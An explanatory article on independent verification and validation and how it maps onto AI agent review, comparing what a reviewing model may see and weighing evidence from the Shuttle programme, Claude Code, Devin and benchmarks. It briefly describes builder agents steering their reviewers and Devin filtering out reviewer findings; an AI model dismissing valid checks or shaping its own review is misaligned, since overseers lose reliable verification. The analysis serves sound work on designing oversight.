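# Specification-Only Review and Independent Verification and Validation

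## What independent verification and validation is, and what a reviewer may be shown

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), an organisation other than the developer checks software or a larger system. Space agencies, armed forces and other buyers of critical systems use it where a fault could kill people or make a mission fail. The checking organisation works out for itself what the software has to do, examines what the developers produced, and reports its findings to the people who decide whether to go ahead. NASA, the US space agency, requires IV&V for some projects. According to *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page of its engineering handbook, these include human spaceflight, anything that costs more than $1 billion over its life, and some cheaper missions with little tolerance for failure.

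Developers of AI systems have recently borrowed the idea. A language model can work as an agent, planning, running commands and editing files in a loop. Because such an agent can write a program, test it, repair it and declare it finished, some designs add another agent as a reviewer. In specification-only review, the reviewing model sees the written requirements and the finished work but not how the work was done. Some hold that seeing this history biases the reviewer. Others reply that a reviewer who doesn't know what the builder decided, and why, will misjudge deliberate choices. Still others think that a specification a machine can execute helps more than additional reviewers. Most of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from the older, human practice.

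### Verification and validation

A specification is a written statement of what a product must do, and each statement in it is a requirement. The artifact is the finished work under review, such as code or a design document. Verification is checking that the artifact matches the specification, while validation is checking that the product meets the need it was built for.

Suppose a specification requires a controller to shut off a pump when the pressure in a tank passes 50 bar. If the code does that, verification succeeds. But if the tank can only withstand 40 bar, validation fails, and comparing the code with the specification will not reveal the problem.

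Standard 1012 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) makes the same distinction. In the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005), verification covers conformance to requirements, and validation covers solving the right problem, for instance by modelling physical laws correctly. The current edition, published in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025), keeps this distinction and also covers hardware and whole systems.

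In practice, verification and validation are done together. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), by a committee that examined the Shuttle's software for NASA, observed that practitioners no longer tried to separate them. The distinction is harder to ignore for a reviewing model. A model that receives only a specification and an artifact can verify the artifact against the specification, and may notice that the specification contradicts itself or looks odd, but it has little basis for validation.

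### Three kinds of independence

The 1993 committee called independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V and split it into technical, managerial and financial independence. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 and NASA's 2022 software assurance standard divide it the same way.

Technical independence concerns people, understanding and tools. The checkers must not have taken part in the development, and they form their own view of the problem and of how the system solves it. The National Research Council wanted the team to reach its understanding "in all instances" without influence from the developers, while IEEE says only that the team should form its own understanding. Both aim for a fresh viewpoint, since people close to a solution overlook subtle errors in it.

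An IV&V team uses or builds its own test and analysis tools. If a separate version would be too expensive, as with a compiler or a flight simulator, the team may share the developers' copy. It then tests the shared tool to make sure a fault in it does not hide a fault in the software. Engineers call this danger a common-mode failure, in which two or more separately made programs or checks fail on the same case. IEEE waives the extra tests for off-the-shelf tools with a long record of use.

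Managerial independence means that an organisation outside both the development group and programme management is responsible for the checking. That organisation chooses which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, what schedule to follow, and which problems to pursue. It delivers its findings to the developers and programme management at the same time. IEEE adds that the developers may not demand to approve the findings first.

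The choice of what to examine matters because nobody can examine everything. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, another handbook page, describes development teams as orders of magnitude larger than their IV&V teams. The IV&V team therefore ranks the software's capabilities by risk and concentrates on the riskiest. If the developers drew up that ranking, they could steer the review away from their weakest work without altering any findings.

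Financial independence means that the developers do not control the IV&V budget, so nobody can cut funding for an inconvenient check or divert it to pay for a late delivery. NASA notes that the IV&V team need not control the budget itself, as long as the team has enough money to finish its work and nobody uses the funding to pressure it.

An organisation can have one kind of independence without another. During the Shuttle programme, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director, not to the programme. But part of its IV&V funding came from the Shuttle programme office, so the National Research Council judged that it was not financially independent.

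### Four forms, and what each gives up

The committee described four arrangements in use at the time. IEEE later graded the same four as rigorous, conditional or minimal on each kind of independence.

| Form | Arrangement | What it gives up, according to the National Research Council | IEEE's grades (technical, managerial, financial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation checks, and reports to a part of the customer that does not develop the software | Nothing | Rigorous, rigorous, rigorous |
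| Modified | Different companies develop and check, but one "prime integrator" directs and funds both | Some technical and managerial independence | Rigorous, conditional, rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own company checks, through a team under different managers | Managerial and financial independence in the customer's eyes, and some technical independence | Conditional, conditional, conditional |
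| Embedded | A team inside the developer checks, under the same managers as the developers | All three | Minimal, minimal, minimal |

The committee's example of the classical form was the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, in which one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. The Shuttle programme combined two forms. Each development contractor had an internal IV&V team, and two outside firms, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, worked in the modified form, reporting to NASA at the same level as the developers. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and examined other parts only when the programme identified them as urgent.

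IEEE holds that the modified form preserves financial independence, because the checkers have a separate budget, and technical independence, because they have separate staff. The committee was more sceptical, because the same organisation directed and funded both sides. They disagree about whether a ring-fenced budget protects a team whose boss is also responsible for the delivery date, and neither source provides data on this.

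Internal and embedded teams also have advantages, chiefly familiarity with the system and quick feedback. The committee warned that an embedded team shares the developers' checklists and meetings, and may approve a faulty group decision without noticing. Any independence it has depends on the diligence of its members.

IEEE also lists an "integrated" form, in which an outside organisation with its own management and funding works alongside the developers and reviews their unfinished work. It rates this form's technical independence as conditional. Under this scheme, a team that works closely with unfinished work loses some of its fresh viewpoint, even when nobody can put pressure on it.

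### What an IV&V team reads

Descriptions of IV&V often shrink it to a sealed room: the team receives the requirements and the finished product, and nothing else. That is not how it works. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the procedure that its IV&V programme follows, has the team start by building an understanding of the system, its goals and its operating environment. The team writes this down and maintains it as its own technical reference. It then works through nearly everything the project produces:

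- concept documents, including whether feasibility studies support the key decisions that rested on them
- requirements
- designs and interfaces
- source code and its documentation
- test plans, test cases and test results
- operating procedures, once the software is in use

The team checks that the requirements themselves are correct, complete, consistent, unambiguous and testable, and that they serve the users' needs. It also checks traceability, the recorded link from each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it. The link has to hold in both directions, since the framework also requires the team to look for capability in the design or code that no requirement calls for. Throughout this work, the team asks whether the software will do what it should, whether it will refrain from doing what it should not, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. A reviewer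 who checks off requirements one at a time mostly answers the first question.

The IV&V team also stays in contact with the developers. Under NASA's framework, IV&V managers should promote technical exchange with them and consider access to the project's issue and risk trackers. The agency's 2022 standard requires the IV&V provider to take part in project reviews and planned software inspections. The team stays independent by interpreting the developers' material itself. Under the same standard, it uses their concept studies and requirements to "develop an independent understanding" of what the project has promised to deliver.

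IEEE does, however, treat some material as compromising independence. An annex on reused software allows substitutes when the normal inputs are missing, including the developer's notebook and interviews with the original team. It lists insight into the design as a benefit of both, and gives the same drawback for each: "Not a totally independent analysis." The standard therefore accepts the developers' own account as evidence but gives it somewhat less weight.

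Specification-only review is therefore narrower than independent verification and validation, the practice used to justify it. The reviewer still has a fresh viewpoint, but skips most of the reading that independent verification and validation involves and usually assumes the specification is correct.

### From organisations to agents

The three kinds of independence apply to software agents only by analogy, and the analogy is imperfect in places. A model has no salary, career or social ties to colleagues. But two sessions of the same model share the same trained weights, which makes them more alike than two human teams ever are.

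Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, translate the three kinds of independence most explicitly. For technical independence, the verifier does not share the builder's conversation or rationale, and may be a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's control loop does not start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with "incentive independence", on the ground that a verifier rewarded for passing work has the same incentive as the builder.

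In a working system the translation comes down to three practical matters.

If the building agent writes the reviewer's instructions, it passes on its own reading of the task. For example, if it asks the reviewer to check that the retry logic handles timeouts, it directs the reviewer to that code and assumes that retrying was right. This damages technical independence, because the reviewer no longer forms its own understanding of the task, and managerial independence, because the building agent has chosen what the reviewer examines.

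Control of the compute budget is the closest equivalent to control of the money. The budget may cap the text the reviewer can read and write, the number of tests it can run, or its time. A coordinating program that can cut a review short to meet a deadline is like a manager who can divert IV&V funds. Training incentives are a separate matter, since a reviewer with a generous budget can still have learned to approve too readily.

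Human IV&V teams report their findings freely, but management usually decides what to do about them. Sion and April keep this arrangement and leave release to a human. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in checks, gives the verifier more authority than the human standards do. The controlling program enforces each verdict, which prevents the agent that produced the work from dismissing a correct rejection but also binds it to a mistaken one.

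A typical orchestrated team has an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the task, starts a builder and a reviewer, writes instructions for both, and decides what to do with the review. Of the four forms of IV&V, this most resembles the embedded one, because the builder and reviewer answer to the same manager and share a budget. It improves on the embedded form in one respect if the reviewer is a fresh instance, meaning a new model session that carries over nothing from earlier ones. Such a reviewer has not been exposed to the builder's discussions. Using another company's model as the reviewer moves the team towards the modified form, with the orchestrator as prime integrator. The team would come close to the classical form only if the customer ran the reviewer separately, with the customer's own instructions and budget, and received the findings directly.

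### What a reviewing model may be shown

Human teams negotiate access to documents, but a model gets only what is in its input. Whoever assembles that input can supply or withhold five kinds of material.

The specification may be anything from a formal document to the user's original request. The artifact is the work itself. It usually includes some author framing, which is anything in the artifact that describes what it does or how good it is. In code, this includes comments and docstrings (short descriptions at the start of a function). The development history is everything produced while making the artifact, including conversation, reasoning, drafts and discarded attempts. A record of decisions is a small, edited part of that history. The repository is the body of code around the artifact. It shows how the new code must fit in, but its log of past changes can also reveal some of the development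 history.

Test results are the least straightforward of the five. Every test needs an oracle, something that decides the correct result for a given input. When the builder writes the tests, the oracle is the builder's own understanding of the task. As Sion and April point out, code and tests based on the same misreading will agree with each other and both be wrong. A reviewer who is shown that these tests passed is therefore seeing the builder's opinion presented as evidence.

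The combinations that matter most for the dispute are these:

| Name | Specification | Artifact | Development history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review with recorded decisions | Yes | Yes | A written selection |
| Specification-only review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Artifact-only review | No | Yes | No |
| Specification-first testing | Yes | No, or only its interface | No |

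Sion and April's scheme begins with specification-first testing. The verifier writes its tests from the specification and the program's public interface, and finalizes them before it sees any code. It may then read the code and add tests, but not change the earlier ones. This is closer to human IV&V than a permanent ban on reading the code, because the verifier forms its own understanding before looking at the design. *OpenSkill* (2026), a system in which agents write reusable skills for themselves, restricts access differently. Its "Independent Verifier" is a fresh session that can open the output files but can't see the code that produced them or the author's conversation and reasoning.

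In this literature, the labels "independent" and "fresh context" need care because they cover several rows of the table. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared ten review conditions. In Cross-Context Review, a new session receives only the artifact, so this is artifact-only review. In another condition, a sub-agent receives the original request and the artifact, which is specification-only review under another name. Both conditions differ from same-session review in the reviewer's access to the history, but only Cross-Context Review also removes the request. An earlier version of the paper mislabelled both conditions, and Song corrected the labels against the experiment's code.

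### Measuring a reviewer

Three terms recur in the experiments. Recall is the share of real defects that a reviewer reports. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real. A false rejection is a reviewer's verdict that correct work violates the specification.

Suppose a reviewer checked 20 functions, 8 with one defect each and 12 correct. It reported 9 functions as faulty: 6 of the defective ones and 3 of the correct ones. Its recall is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its precision is 6 out of 9, or 67%. It falsely rejected 3 of the 12 correct functions, or 25%. Some studies combine recall and precision into one score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here about 0.71.

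No single figure is enough to judge a reviewer. A reviewer that rejected all 20 functions would have perfect recall but only 40% precision, because it would also reject the 12 correct ones. Precision also depends on how much of the work is faulty. If the original reviewer checked 200 functions containing the same 8 defects and made errors at the same rates, it would still find 6 defects, but it would reject 48 of the 192 correct functions and its precision would fall to 11%. An experiment that plants several errors in every artifact can therefore make a reviewer look far more precise than it would be on mostly correct code.

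## The case for hiding the development history from the reviewer

The argument for hiding the development history is that a reviewer who knows how the developers did the work adopts their assumptions. Suppose the developer of a pump controller finds that the pressure sensor is noisy and decides to average its readings over ten seconds. A reviewer who has followed that discussion sees a sensible answer to a real problem. But the requirement says the pump must stop when the pressure passes 50 bar, and a reviewer who has only the requirement and the code is more likely to notice that the pump can run for several seconds above that limit.

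Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, make the case for human teams. They describe the IV&V team as "unfettered by the events occurring during the generation of requirements". Because the team has no duty to defend those events, it can criticise the result freely. They cite the software engineer Barry Boehm, who held that checking works best when the checker is independent of both the specification's author and the developer. They also repeat questions from an IV&V textbook, such as whether a meat inspector should work for the packing house.

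The meat inspector may know exactly what is wrong with the meat but keep quiet for fear of the employer. Having someone other than the plant employ the inspector solves that, even if the inspector reads every document in the plant. The pump reviewer is honest but has absorbed the developer's way of looking at the problem. Only the pump reviewer's case gives a reason to hide the development history, and it also carries over more easily to a model, which has no job to lose.

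### Evidence from human teams

The closest thing to an experiment is a study that NASA's Langley Research Center funded in the 1990s to evaluate the US Army's IV&V method. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) describes how two separate groups received identical requirements, and each designed, coded and tested its own program. Only one group had an IV&V team. In each phase, the researchers recorded when each group found its faults and how long it took to remove them.

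Arthur and Nance report that the group with the IV&V team found errors a full phase earlier and spent half as much effort removing them. The technical report on the study, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), also found that this group's program was substantially more robust in a test of operational correctness. The group's documentation was better too, which the researchers attributed to the IV&V team insisting that the developers resolve every anomaly it noted.

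These effects are large, but the study compared only one group with IV&V to one without. The researchers ran significance tests, but these cannot separate the effect of IV&V from other differences between the two groups of programmers. One unusually good programmer could account for much of the result. The IV&V team also added people, and extra reviewers from inside the group might have helped as well. Arthur and Nance say the other group did its own verification and validation, though not independently, which makes the comparison fairer if the two efforts were of similar size. Arthur took part in the study and advocates IV&V. An earlier report, *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), gives the same findings on detection and repair, but it appears to describe the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

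*A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports, by contrast, that IV&V neither helped the process nor improved the product when NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory used it on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects. The laboratory compared them with two similar past projects on measures such as productivity and reliability. Comparing new projects with old ones is also a weak design, though this study at least had two projects on each side. The null result matters because IV&V can be expensive. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate that it adds 10 to 18 percent to development costs, although they also cite a study in which savings on repairs recovered most or all of that when IV&V began with the requirements.

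*Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) analyses the issues that the outside IV&V contractor raised about the Space Shuttle's flight software between 1988 and 1999, concentrating on the 164 most serious. Of these, 80 led to proposed changes, including 13 for defects that could have endangered a mission. Another 20 were queries about the developers' testing, and the remaining 64 turned out not to be defects. Shuttle missions had flown with nine errors of the worst kind before IV&V began in 1988, and with only one afterwards, which was in code that did not run.

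The 80 changes are good evidence that the contractor found things the developers had missed. The fall from nine errors to one is harder to interpret, because the software was maturing and the developers may have improved their own methods over the same years. The 64 false alarms are 39% of the total. Zelkowitz and Rus count them partly as a benefit, because they showed that some of the documentation was unclear to a fresh reader, but answering each one took time.

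We can't learn much from this about hiding the history, because the Shuttle's checkers had plenty of access to it. They sat with the developers, talked to them informally and in meetings, and spent most of their time evaluating the developers' own test results. They also tracked issues from earlier releases and used them to judge new proposals.

Another Shuttle study suggests that such access can help. In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) examined 695 errors that an IV&V team found in a system for updating flight data on launch day. In components with a full set of requirements and design documents, the team found 88% of the errors before coding began, compared with 25% in components with incomplete documents. Part of this gap exists simply because the team couldn't find errors in design documents that didn't exist. The study also had no comparison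 group and didn't rank the errors by severity. But a team that had seen only the requirements and the finished code could not have found those errors before coding began.

The National Research Council went further and said the greatest value of verification and validation lies in "the interaction between the developer and V&V organizations". So the human evidence gives moderate support to using separate checkers and very little to hiding the development history from them. These studies compared projects with and without an IV&V team, or counted what a team found, but did not compare a team that knew the history with one that did not.

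### Why the history might mislead a model

The case for isolating a model therefore has to rest mainly on how models behave, and its supporters offer three reasons.

One reason to hide the development history is that models overlook errors in their own output. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own output. Models often corrected the error when it appeared to be the user's but not when it appeared to be their own. Tsui calls this the "self-correction blind spot" and measured an average rate of 64.5% across 14 models.

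That figure does not estimate how many defects a same-session reviewer would miss. Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" after the faulty output reduced the blind spot by 89%, which suggests that the models could find the errors but lacked a cue to look for them. An instruction to review the work is a much stronger cue. Tsui also planted the errors, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model has reasoned its way to a mistake over a long session.

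The second reason is that a model produces text that fits what came before, so its verdict tends to agree with earlier turns. If the session contains several statements that averaging the pressure readings is the right fix, a verdict that accepts the averaging fits better than one that rejects it. A separate reviewer that received the transcript could be swayed in the same way, even if it was a different company's model.

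The third reason is that models become less accurate as their input grows, which developers call context rot. An agent that has worked for hours has accumulated file listings, command output and abandoned attempts, all of which draw the model's attention away from the one line that matters.

People tend to offer these reasons together, but they predict different things:

| Reason | What does the harm | What should help without hiding the whole history | Defects most likely to slip through |
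|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction blind spot | The work appears as the model's own output | Presenting the work and its history as someone else's | Any in the model's own output |
| Agreement with earlier turns | Statements that favour the builder's choices | Listing the decisions without the arguments for them | Those the builder defended |
| Loss of accuracy in long contexts | The amount of text | A short summary | Any, and more of them as the session gets longer |

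Suppose the reviewer receives a one-sentence note saying that the controller averages its readings because the sensor is noisy. If the problem is the blind spot or the length of the session, a fresh reviewer could read this note without harm. If the problem is agreement, the note alone could do damage, because it contains the argument that might persuade the reviewer to accept the fault. So only agreement justifies strict isolation, while the other two problems justify starting a new session and keeping its input short.

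### Systems that start the reviewer afresh

Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, built a team of agents to look for signs of new particles in simulated collider data. A "researcher" agent plans the analysis and gives programming tasks to a "coder". The coder keeps its earlier conversation, but the code reviewer is a new instance every time. The reviewer compares the code with the researcher's task description and general requirements, then sends its verdict and comments to the coder, which may revise the code or return it to the researcher unchanged.

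This is specification-only review, except that the specification comes from another agent. If the researcher has misunderstood the physics, the reviewer will check the code against that misunderstanding. A separate "logic reviewer", which checks the researcher's conclusions, also starts with a clean context, but its input is the researcher's own statement of the goal, the work done and how to interpret the results. The team's best solutions were about as good as the best human results on the same dataset, but this is little evidence for clean contexts because the study was designed to compare models and prompting strategies.

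Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes about 90% of its own code. Before a change becomes a pull request (a proposal to merge it into the main code), a second agent examines the changed lines in a fresh context, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

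The fresh reviewer is only one of the checks that might explain this. Each change also goes through automated tests, a group of agents that search for bugs and vote on the findings, a security review and, if it is risky enough, human approval. Reverts are also an imperfect measure, because the team can deal with some faults by switching a feature off. Repeated review has drawbacks too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlighted a pull request, described in the same post, that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A reviewer that starts afresh each round has no record of which objections are settled, which may make such loops more likely.

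### Cognition's change of mind

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is the most interesting case because it originally argued for sharing history between agents. In June 2025 its co-founder Walden Yan published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. *Context Engineering* (2025), a blog post about the article, quotes its principle that agents should share full traces, meaning complete records of what each has done. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, likens splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone, in which information disappears at each handover.

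In April 2026 Cognition (2026) announced a follow-up by Yan, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. Cognition's blog summarises its thesis as the claim that a narrower class of systems now works, in which several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a detailed summary of the post, shows that Cognition still wants agents to share as much context as possible, except in code review, where Devin and the reviewing agent deliberately share none beforehand.

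The exception is less of a contradiction than it seems. In 2025, Yan worried that agents working in parallel would build conflicting decisions about style or unusual inputs into the same program. A reviewer that doesn't write code can't cause that problem directly.

Cognition also doesn't rely on the comparison with human reviewers. In ZenML's account, it regards models as systems that depend on their context and have no ego to protect. Its main argument is that a clean context avoids context rot, because the reviewer looks only at the changed lines and rediscovers whatever else it needs by reading the code. Any bias the two agents share would come from training, which Cognition assumes is good. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because a clean context doesn't prevent errors that both agents make for the same reason.

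This design differs from specification-only review in that the reviewer works without the specification, which makes it artifact-only review. Cognition considers that an advantage, because the reviewer can object to something the user asked for, such as an insecure way of writing the code. A reviewer who had the specification might just confirm that the code does what was requested. But without it, the reviewer cannot reliably notice that a required feature is missing.

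Devin also filters the findings. It uses its knowledge of the user's instructions and earlier decisions to discard reports that would lead to endless loops, work outside the task or disobedience to the user. The development history therefore still affects which findings are acted on, through the agent whose work was reviewed. *VReAct* prevents such dismissals by making the verifier's verdict binding. Cognition accepts the risk that Devin will dismiss a real bug, in return for fewer pointless changes.

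ZenML reports that the reviewer catches an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and that about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors and security vulnerabilities. These figures suggest that the review is useful, but they don't show what share of the bugs it catches. Two bugs would be half the total if Devin typically leaves four in a pull request, but a tenth if it leaves twenty. The average also doesn't show how many other reports were false alarms. Most importantly, the figures don't show that isolation makes the review useful. The same reviewer might have found one bug, or three, if it had seen Devin's session, and any capable model told to hunt for bugs would probably find something on a second look.

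Comparing bug counts from before and after Cognition introduced the reviewer wouldn't settle this either, because the work under review was also changing quickly. In *The Age of Async Agents*, Latent Space's podcast interview with Yan, the host says that Devin's share of commits to Cognition's own repositories rose from 16% in January to 80% in March. A proper test would run one reviewer on the same pull requests with and without Devin's session, keep the instructions and budget the same, and check its reports against known bugs. Song's comparison of review conditions is closer to this than any production figure. Adding a run with irrelevant text as long as the session would help show whether the harm comes from the history's content or just its length.

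## The case for showing the reviewer what was decided and why

A reviewer cannot check a decision it has never seen, and a written specification rarely contains every decision. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example. A developer asks for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design document specifies five minutes. A reviewer who has only the document can explain exactly when a command expires and still approve the wrong design, because the correct value appears only in the conversation.

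The example shows a weakness in the rule that a reviewer should see the specification but not the development history. A message in which the user settles a value halfway through a conversation is part of the history, but it is also a requirement. A system that withholds the whole conversation therefore withholds part of the specification.

Some omissions are easier to notice. The same design calls for event logging but leaves out a decision to turn off disk writes during tests. Farrag points out that even someone who missed the discussion might ask how the tests avoid writing to disk. A changed value prompts no such question, so the argument for giving the reviewer access to the discussion is stronger in that case.

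### Contact and delay in the Shuttle report

Supporters of access can also appeal to the older practice of IV&V. The National Research Council highly valued contact between developers and checkers because checkers who work in parallel with developers give them constant feedback, which builds safety and quality into the system from the beginning. Air Force representatives told the committee that IV&V had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that its findings took longer to reach the developers the further the IV&V team was from daily development.

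These remarks support access less than they seem to. The committee praised feedback that goes mainly from the checkers to the developers, and a team can report its findings promptly without knowing why the developers made each choice. According to the same chapter, the team should form its understanding without the developers' influence. The committee bases its point about delay on a presentation and gives no figures.

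The main source of delay is also different for agents. A model can return a review within minutes however isolated it is, so most of the delay comes from waiting until the work is finished. Suppose the builder of the pump controller decides in the first hour to average the pressure readings, and other code comes to depend on the averaged value. A reviewer who first sees the controller at the end may find the fault, but by then the repair is larger. If the reviewer had seen the decision when the builder made it, an objection would have required almost no rework.

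### What gets lost on the way to the specification

A specification may omit agreed values, rejected alternatives, deliberate exceptions, and the reasons for constraints, all of which appear in the drafting conversation. In a worked example from *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026), an engineer and an agent are changing how a service sends notifications to other systems. The engineer interrupts to rule out retrying at a fixed interval, because the retries would overwhelm the receiving system just as it recovered from an outage. The agent switches to growing, randomised delays, and nobody writes any documentation. A later reviewer who knows only that the service must retry failed deliveries could easily accept a fixed interval, or even recommend one because it is simpler.

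Deliberate exceptions cause the opposite error, a false rejection. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) uses the term "Decision Shadow" for the reasoning lost when a developer commits a change, meaning saves it to the project's permanent history. In the paper's sample record, a login service returns inconsistent error codes when a user's session expires, so the new code treats a whole family of errors as an expired session and renews the session. The record includes a warning to future developers not to narrow this handling without checking how the service behaves. It also lists two rejected alternatives: longer sessions, which would break a security policy, and renewal on a timer, which could make two operations collide. Without this record, a reviewer would have good reason to call the error handling careless, and a builder who acted on that judgment could bring back the original bug.

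Commit messages do not reliably record what was decided and why. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) compared 277 commit messages with the changes they described. On average, a message captured 63% of the kinds of change made. The stated reason was usually the immediate goal, such as supporting another platform, and seldom the need behind it. The study covers only modifications to agent skills, so commit messages for other software may be better.

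Human reviewers often look for the reasons behind a change when nobody has supplied them. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) studied developers at one company who thought aloud during real code reviews. Many opened the issue tracker to find out what a change was for, and one said this was the first thing to establish. In the *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013), reviewers examined scientists' code without contact with the scientists. All but one missed the working relationship and shared goals of a normal review, and most mentioned the discussions they would usually have. One said that small changes in how to interpret numbers can matter a great deal and get lost without discussion. These studies show what reviewers want, but not that they find more defects when they get it.

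### A record of decisions is different from a defence

The reviewer can work from a record of what people agreed, such as the 60-second limit, without seeing the whole conversation. The record can leave out arguments that the result is good, such as a paragraph on why the finished timeout code is robust.

It is harder to decide whether the reviewer should see the reasons, because a reason can help the reviewer check a decision or simply persuade them to accept it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, wants justification treated as part of the decision "rather than as a defense appended to it". The test is whether the record contains something another person could show to be wrong. Lumbroso's format includes the options, the recommendation and who made it, the rationale, the confidence level and its grounds, and the evidence or change of circumstances that would reverse the decision.

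Applied to the pump controller, most of these parts give the reviewer something to work with:

| Material | Pump example | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and its author | The builder chose to average readings over ten seconds | Gives the reviewer a choice to compare with the requirement |
| Rejected option | A better sensor, because of its cost | Saves the reviewer from proposing it again |
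| Reason | Single readings jump by several bar | Makes a claim the reviewer can check against sensor data |
| Reversal condition | Stop averaging if the pump must shut off immediately above 50 bar | Leads the reviewer straight to the fault |
| Defence | Averaging is standard practice and makes the controller safer | Encourages approval and gives the reviewer little to check |

Who made the decision matters as much as what was decided. If the customer asked for the averaging, the reviewer should check that the code does it and report the conflict with the 50-bar requirement as a problem in the specification. If the builder chose it alone, the note is only evidence of what the builder thought, and a reviewer who treats it as a requirement will approve any mistake the builder made.

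Lumbroso describes a case in which a stated reason exposed an error. Lumbroso maintains a widely used tool that frees disk space on machines that run automated jobs. A draft record for the tool recommended switching one option off by default, but a collaborator checked the code and found that the option was already off by default and had been since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation and left the mistake visible in the record. This is one case from the format's designer, who does not claim that the format caused the discovery.

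There is also evidence that explanations can do harm. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In later work by Kim and colleagues, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. These experiments involved people judging a model's answers, so the results may not carry over to a model reviewing code. But they suggest giving the reviewer reasons it can check and leaving out general assurances.

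A model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Lumbroso proposes a test in which a second reader sees only the record and predicts whether the decision would change if the task changed in a specified way. The original model then does both versions of the task from scratch, without the record. For example, if the model averaged the readings because the sensor was noisy, it should not average them when the sensor is quiet. A wrong prediction might mean that the record is false or that the model behaves inconsistently. Lumbroso has not yet reported results from this test.

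Stetsenko's format is closer to ready for a team to adopt, because it puts the record in the commit message. A dozen lines replace a conversation that may run to thousands of words. However, those lines can include how confident the author is and what the author tested, which brings back some of the defence. A team could remove those fields to give the reviewer only the decisions. Stetsenko proposes a six-month trial with two teams but has not run one.

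### Defects that depend on code elsewhere

A reviewer may also need access to the repository to read code that the builder did not change. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real vulnerability in Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs. These programs store some of their data in numbered tables. A change made a function that fills tables expect a different numbering scheme, but one unchanged caller still used the old scheme. For imported tables, the same number can refer to different tables under the two schemes, so the program could access the wrong one. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines might warn vaguely about invalid numbers, but could not identify the fault.

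This case supports giving the reviewer access to the repository, but it provides no evidence for giving access to the development history. Yang and colleagues gave their agents the changed lines, the commit message and the surrounding code, but no version history or review discussion. Across 265 such tasks, eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. Access to the right file was often not enough. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. Recall fell from about 70% when the flaw involved one file to under 40% when it involved five or more.

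*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such dependence is. Eighty software engineers labeled 1,505 valid review comments on 200 pull requests. A reviewer could make 754 of the comments from the changed lines alone. Another 518 required the whole file, and 233 required the wider repository or the pull request's description. Models generated about three quarters of the comments, which the engineers then checked. If models tend to miss problems that depend on distant code, the true share of such problems is higher.

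More context did not automatically help the models in this benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues added three pieces of code chosen by similarity of meaning, F1 fell for four of five models and rose for the other, but every change was smaller than 0.01. Individual failures show why. In one, a keyword search returned part of a translation file, the bare text "function()", and a stray number. The model then warned that an import might be missing, which it could have checked by looking at the top of the file under review.

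An agent that chooses what to read can avoid this. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision rose from 9% without added code to 40% as an agent, but its recall fell from 43% to 10%. The agent was also instructed to report only problems it was certain of, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting it choose what to read. All the models in the study are now several generations old.

### What current tools let their reviewers read

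Farrag examined the documentation of eight tools for writing and reviewing specifications. Seven describe a review step. Of these, four call for a fresh context, one lets the reviewer use the drafting discussion, and two do not specify whether the reviewer sees it. Four have the reviewer consult code, but only two list the original requirements among the reviewer's inputs.

The last figure is the most worrying because a tool can follow the advice to start afresh and still leave the reviewer without the standard it needs. However, the survey covers only what the documentation permits, and a user or coordinating agent may give the reviewer more in practice.

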